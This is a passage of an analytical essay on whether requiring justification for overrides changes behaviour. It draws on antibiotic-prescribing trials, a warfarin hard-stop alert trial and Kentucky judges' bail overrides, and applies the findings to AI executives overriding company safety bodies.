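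Meeker and colleagues published the results of that trial in 2016. As CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes, it involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers assigned each practice at random to receive none, one or several of these measures:

- **Accountable justification:** a clinician who ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines had to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given".
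- **Suggested alternatives:** the computer listed other treatments.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email told clinicians how their rate of unnecessary prescribing compared with that of the best performers.

The justification measure applied "comply or explain" to each prescription. Clinicians could still prescribe without anyone approving their reason, but any colleague who later opened the patient's record could read the reason or see that none had been given.

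Unnecessary prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points in the practices that required a reason. It also fell by 11 points in the control practices, which had none of the three measures, so the requirement reduced it by about 7 points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points. Peer comparison reduced prescribing by about 5 points, and the suggested alternatives had no clear effect. Hedt and Gersema, in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, say the two successful measures reduced prescribing by 16 to 18 points compared with the control group, but those figures are the total falls and include the 11 points also seen in the control practices.

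The same group had found no effect in a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% across all participants, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the three measures. The review gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, where 1 would mean no effect, with a range from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm, so it does not contradict the main trial. It suggests that doctors who have just taken a course on antibiotics, and know that researchers are counting their prescriptions, may change their prescribing a good deal without having to justify it.

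Doctors could also have bypassed the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, such as a sinus infection, for which an antibiotic may be appropriate. In the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, which wouldn't have happened if participants had only relabelled their patients. The pilot doesn't show whether doctors in the main trial relabelled patients this way.

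### After the prompt disappeared

The researchers switched off all three measures after 18 months and followed the practices for another year. CIDRAP reports these rates of unnecessary prescribing:

| Group | When the measures ended | A year later | Gap to control at the end of the measures | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
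| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

About four-fifths of the gap between the justification group and the control group disappeared, partly because the control practices kept improving but mostly because doctors who no longer had to type a reason went back to prescribing. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. These gaps are only a rough guide, because some practices had received more than one measure. After the researchers adjusted for this, only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group.

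Researchers have suggested that doctors quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing on their screens, whereas a doctor who has spent 18 months hearing about top performers may come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. Even the effect of peer comparison fades. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* describes a different programme of teaching and peer feedback at 29 practices, which lowered antibiotic prescribing from 35.2% of visits to 23.0%. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the improvement was lost. The comparison had no control group, so other changes over the same years may have affected the figures.

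Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up of the Boston and Los Angeles practices, told Hedt and Gersema that it may make sense for clinics to keep the measures permanently. The measures are cheap, and the evidence that justification alone changes habits lastingly is poor.

### A block that worked too well

Typing a sentence takes little effort. In 2010, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania reported on an alert that took much more effort to override. Warfarin thins the blood, and patients who take it with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked an order for the two drugs together unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* reports that the clinician had to call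 the pharmacy.

The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this block or the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. Clinicians who faced the block dropped the order for at least ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) for those who got the usual warning. Few other measures in this section changed behaviour as much.

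After about six months, the university's institutional review board, its research ethics committee, stopped the trial. The block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four was harmed. Some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs, and about 300 a year received them at the university's two hospitals.

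If the clinicians facing the block had dropped orders at the same rate as the others, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111. So the block prevented roughly 85 orders and caused four serious delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure. Its main measure was whether clinicians dropped the order, not whether they were right to drop it.

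The review board had at first refused to allow the study because its members thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from half of the clinicians would be unethical. They were right about the effect on prescribing but had not foreseen the delays.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. But it also reported that more patients developed surgical wound infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

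A milder version of the block had much less effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the other saw an ordinary warning. Having to respond made no detectable difference. Clinicians can easily get used to one more click, and they already override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to the review of 69 studies.

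### Kentucky judges and the two-word reason

Judges in Kentucky also had to give a reason for an override, but hardly anyone checked it. Soon after an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case and reports the defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high. The judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%.

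A judge who disagreed with the recommendation could override it by giving a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. According to The Intercept (2020), nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of defendants released rose by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. The Intercept reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits while the rule was still in force, whereas doctors in the antibiotic trial did so after the researchers removed the prompt.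 The judges had presumably learned that they would face no consequences for giving a weak reason.

Some of those overrides may have been sensible, so a low override rate would not by itself have meant better decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier article on the same law, Stevenson found that missed court dates and new crimes before trial increased along with releases.

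Albright asks why the recommendation had any effect, since judges could already see the risk levels before 2011 and used them in about 80% of cases. She compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a control group. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation raised release without payment by 30–40%. For people facing minor charges with no risk factors, the increase was about 15 percentage points, even though the score could have added little information about their cases.

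Her explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. In her model, a judge requires money when

**chance of jail × cost of jailing < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant released without money bail has a 10% chance of missing court or committing a crime, and that the judge would then receive 100 points of blame. The expected blame is 10 points. If the judge requires bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. The judge considers that as bad as 14 points of blame, or 7 on average, so the judge requires bail. Once the legislature recommends release, the judge can cite the recommendation, and the blame falls to 50 points. The expected blame is now 5 points, so the judge releases the defendant without bail.

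This account is plausible, but the duty to give a reason for departing from the recommendation began at the same time as the recommendation itself. Some of the effect may have come from the small effort of giving a reason, and the figures don't show how much. If Albright is right, a safety body's objection makes it riskier for an executive to go ahead, while its approval spreads the blame for a launch that the executive might otherwise have hesitated over.

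The Intercept describes a 2019 study which found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set cash bail for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones. Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as higher risk when the defendant was Black. Her own article found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions, so the uneven overrides may not have widened the overall gap. They are still a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons, because "flight risk" sounds acceptable in any single case and the pattern appears only across many cases. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary in the Kentucky Law Journal, recommends regular training for judges. Regularly publishing each judge's overrides would probably do more, because it would resemble the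 peer comparison that worked on doctors.

### When having to explain improves a judgment

Psychologists have studied the same question in the laboratory, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that expecting to explain a decision makes people more careful and self-critical only under specific conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is more interested in how they reached the decision than in the result, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

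People who must justify a decision tend to adopt their audience's opinion if they know it, which saves them the effort of thinking. If they have already committed to a decision, they look for arguments that they were right. Lerner and Tetlock call this defensive bolstering, and it can leave people more attached to a bad decision than if nobody had asked them to justify it.

The antibiotic prompt met the timing condition because it appeared before the doctor had completed the order. But doctors could easily guess what a colleague reading the record would think, so some may have conformed without thinking any harder. Conforming does little harm when the guideline is right, as it usually is about colds, but it would be worse in a company whose safety body had misjudged a risk. In Kentucky, judges gave their reasons to a court officer whose job was to pass on information. The judges had more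 cause to fear the public, which notices when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely notices when someone stays in jail unnecessarily.

Many executives give their reasons at the worst time, after they have publicly committed to a decision. A chief executive who has announced a launch date before the safety body reports will probably defend that date when asked for written reasons. Asking for the reasons before anyone sets a date would be closer to the conditions in which Lerner and Tetlock found better thinking.

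### From clinics and courts to executives

The contrast between the doctors and the judges suggests that where a reason goes matters more than whether someone has to give one. A doctor's reason stayed in a record that colleagues would use, and they could see if the box was empty. An AI company could similarly have the safety report on each new model automatically include whether the chief executive followed the advisers' recommendation, with the reason or the words "no reason given". The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two groups also differed in their work, their incentives and how researchers studied them.

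A specific reader who can ask questions, such as the regulator of British nuclear sites, would also help. An executive who writes for "stakeholders" may never hear from any. The effect of a prompt can fade even while the rule remains, so the reader has to keep asking questions and ideally compare each year's reasons with the last.

Strom's trial suggests that approval rights will sometimes hold up something that should go ahead if only a slow procedure can lift a block. An example would be an urgent update that fixes a dangerous flaw in a model already in use. The hospitals found the four delays because researchers were monitoring patients. A company that gives a safety body the power to block would need to record what each block delayed and have someone available who could lift a block at short notice.

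It is uncertain how far these findings apply to executives, mainly because executives have more to gain. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic loses a few minutes and perhaps a patient's goodwill, and writing a sentence in the record is about as much of a burden. An executive may be weighing a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the trouble of writing a page negligible, so only the exposure could matter. The judges had more at stake than the doctors, since a judge can lose an election over a single notorious release, and having to give a few words of explanation had little effect on them.

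Executives also override safety bodies rarely, which makes the effect of a new rule hard to measure. Meeker and colleagues needed thousands of visits to detect a difference of 7 points, and a company with five disputed launches a year could not tell in a decade whether a rule had worked. But people are less likely to get used to a requirement to justify overrides if they rarely meet it. A chief executive who faces it once a year may take it more seriously than a doctor who sees a dozen alerts in a morning. Peer comparison would be hard to copy because there are few leading AI companies and their decisions are not very similar.

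Executives can often choose who hears them justify an override, as OpenAI's chief executive does when he appoints his safety advisers. The doctors could not choose who would open a patient's record next, and the judges could not choose the voters. An executive who picks his audience knows in advance what they want to hear, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people in that position stop thinking and conform.
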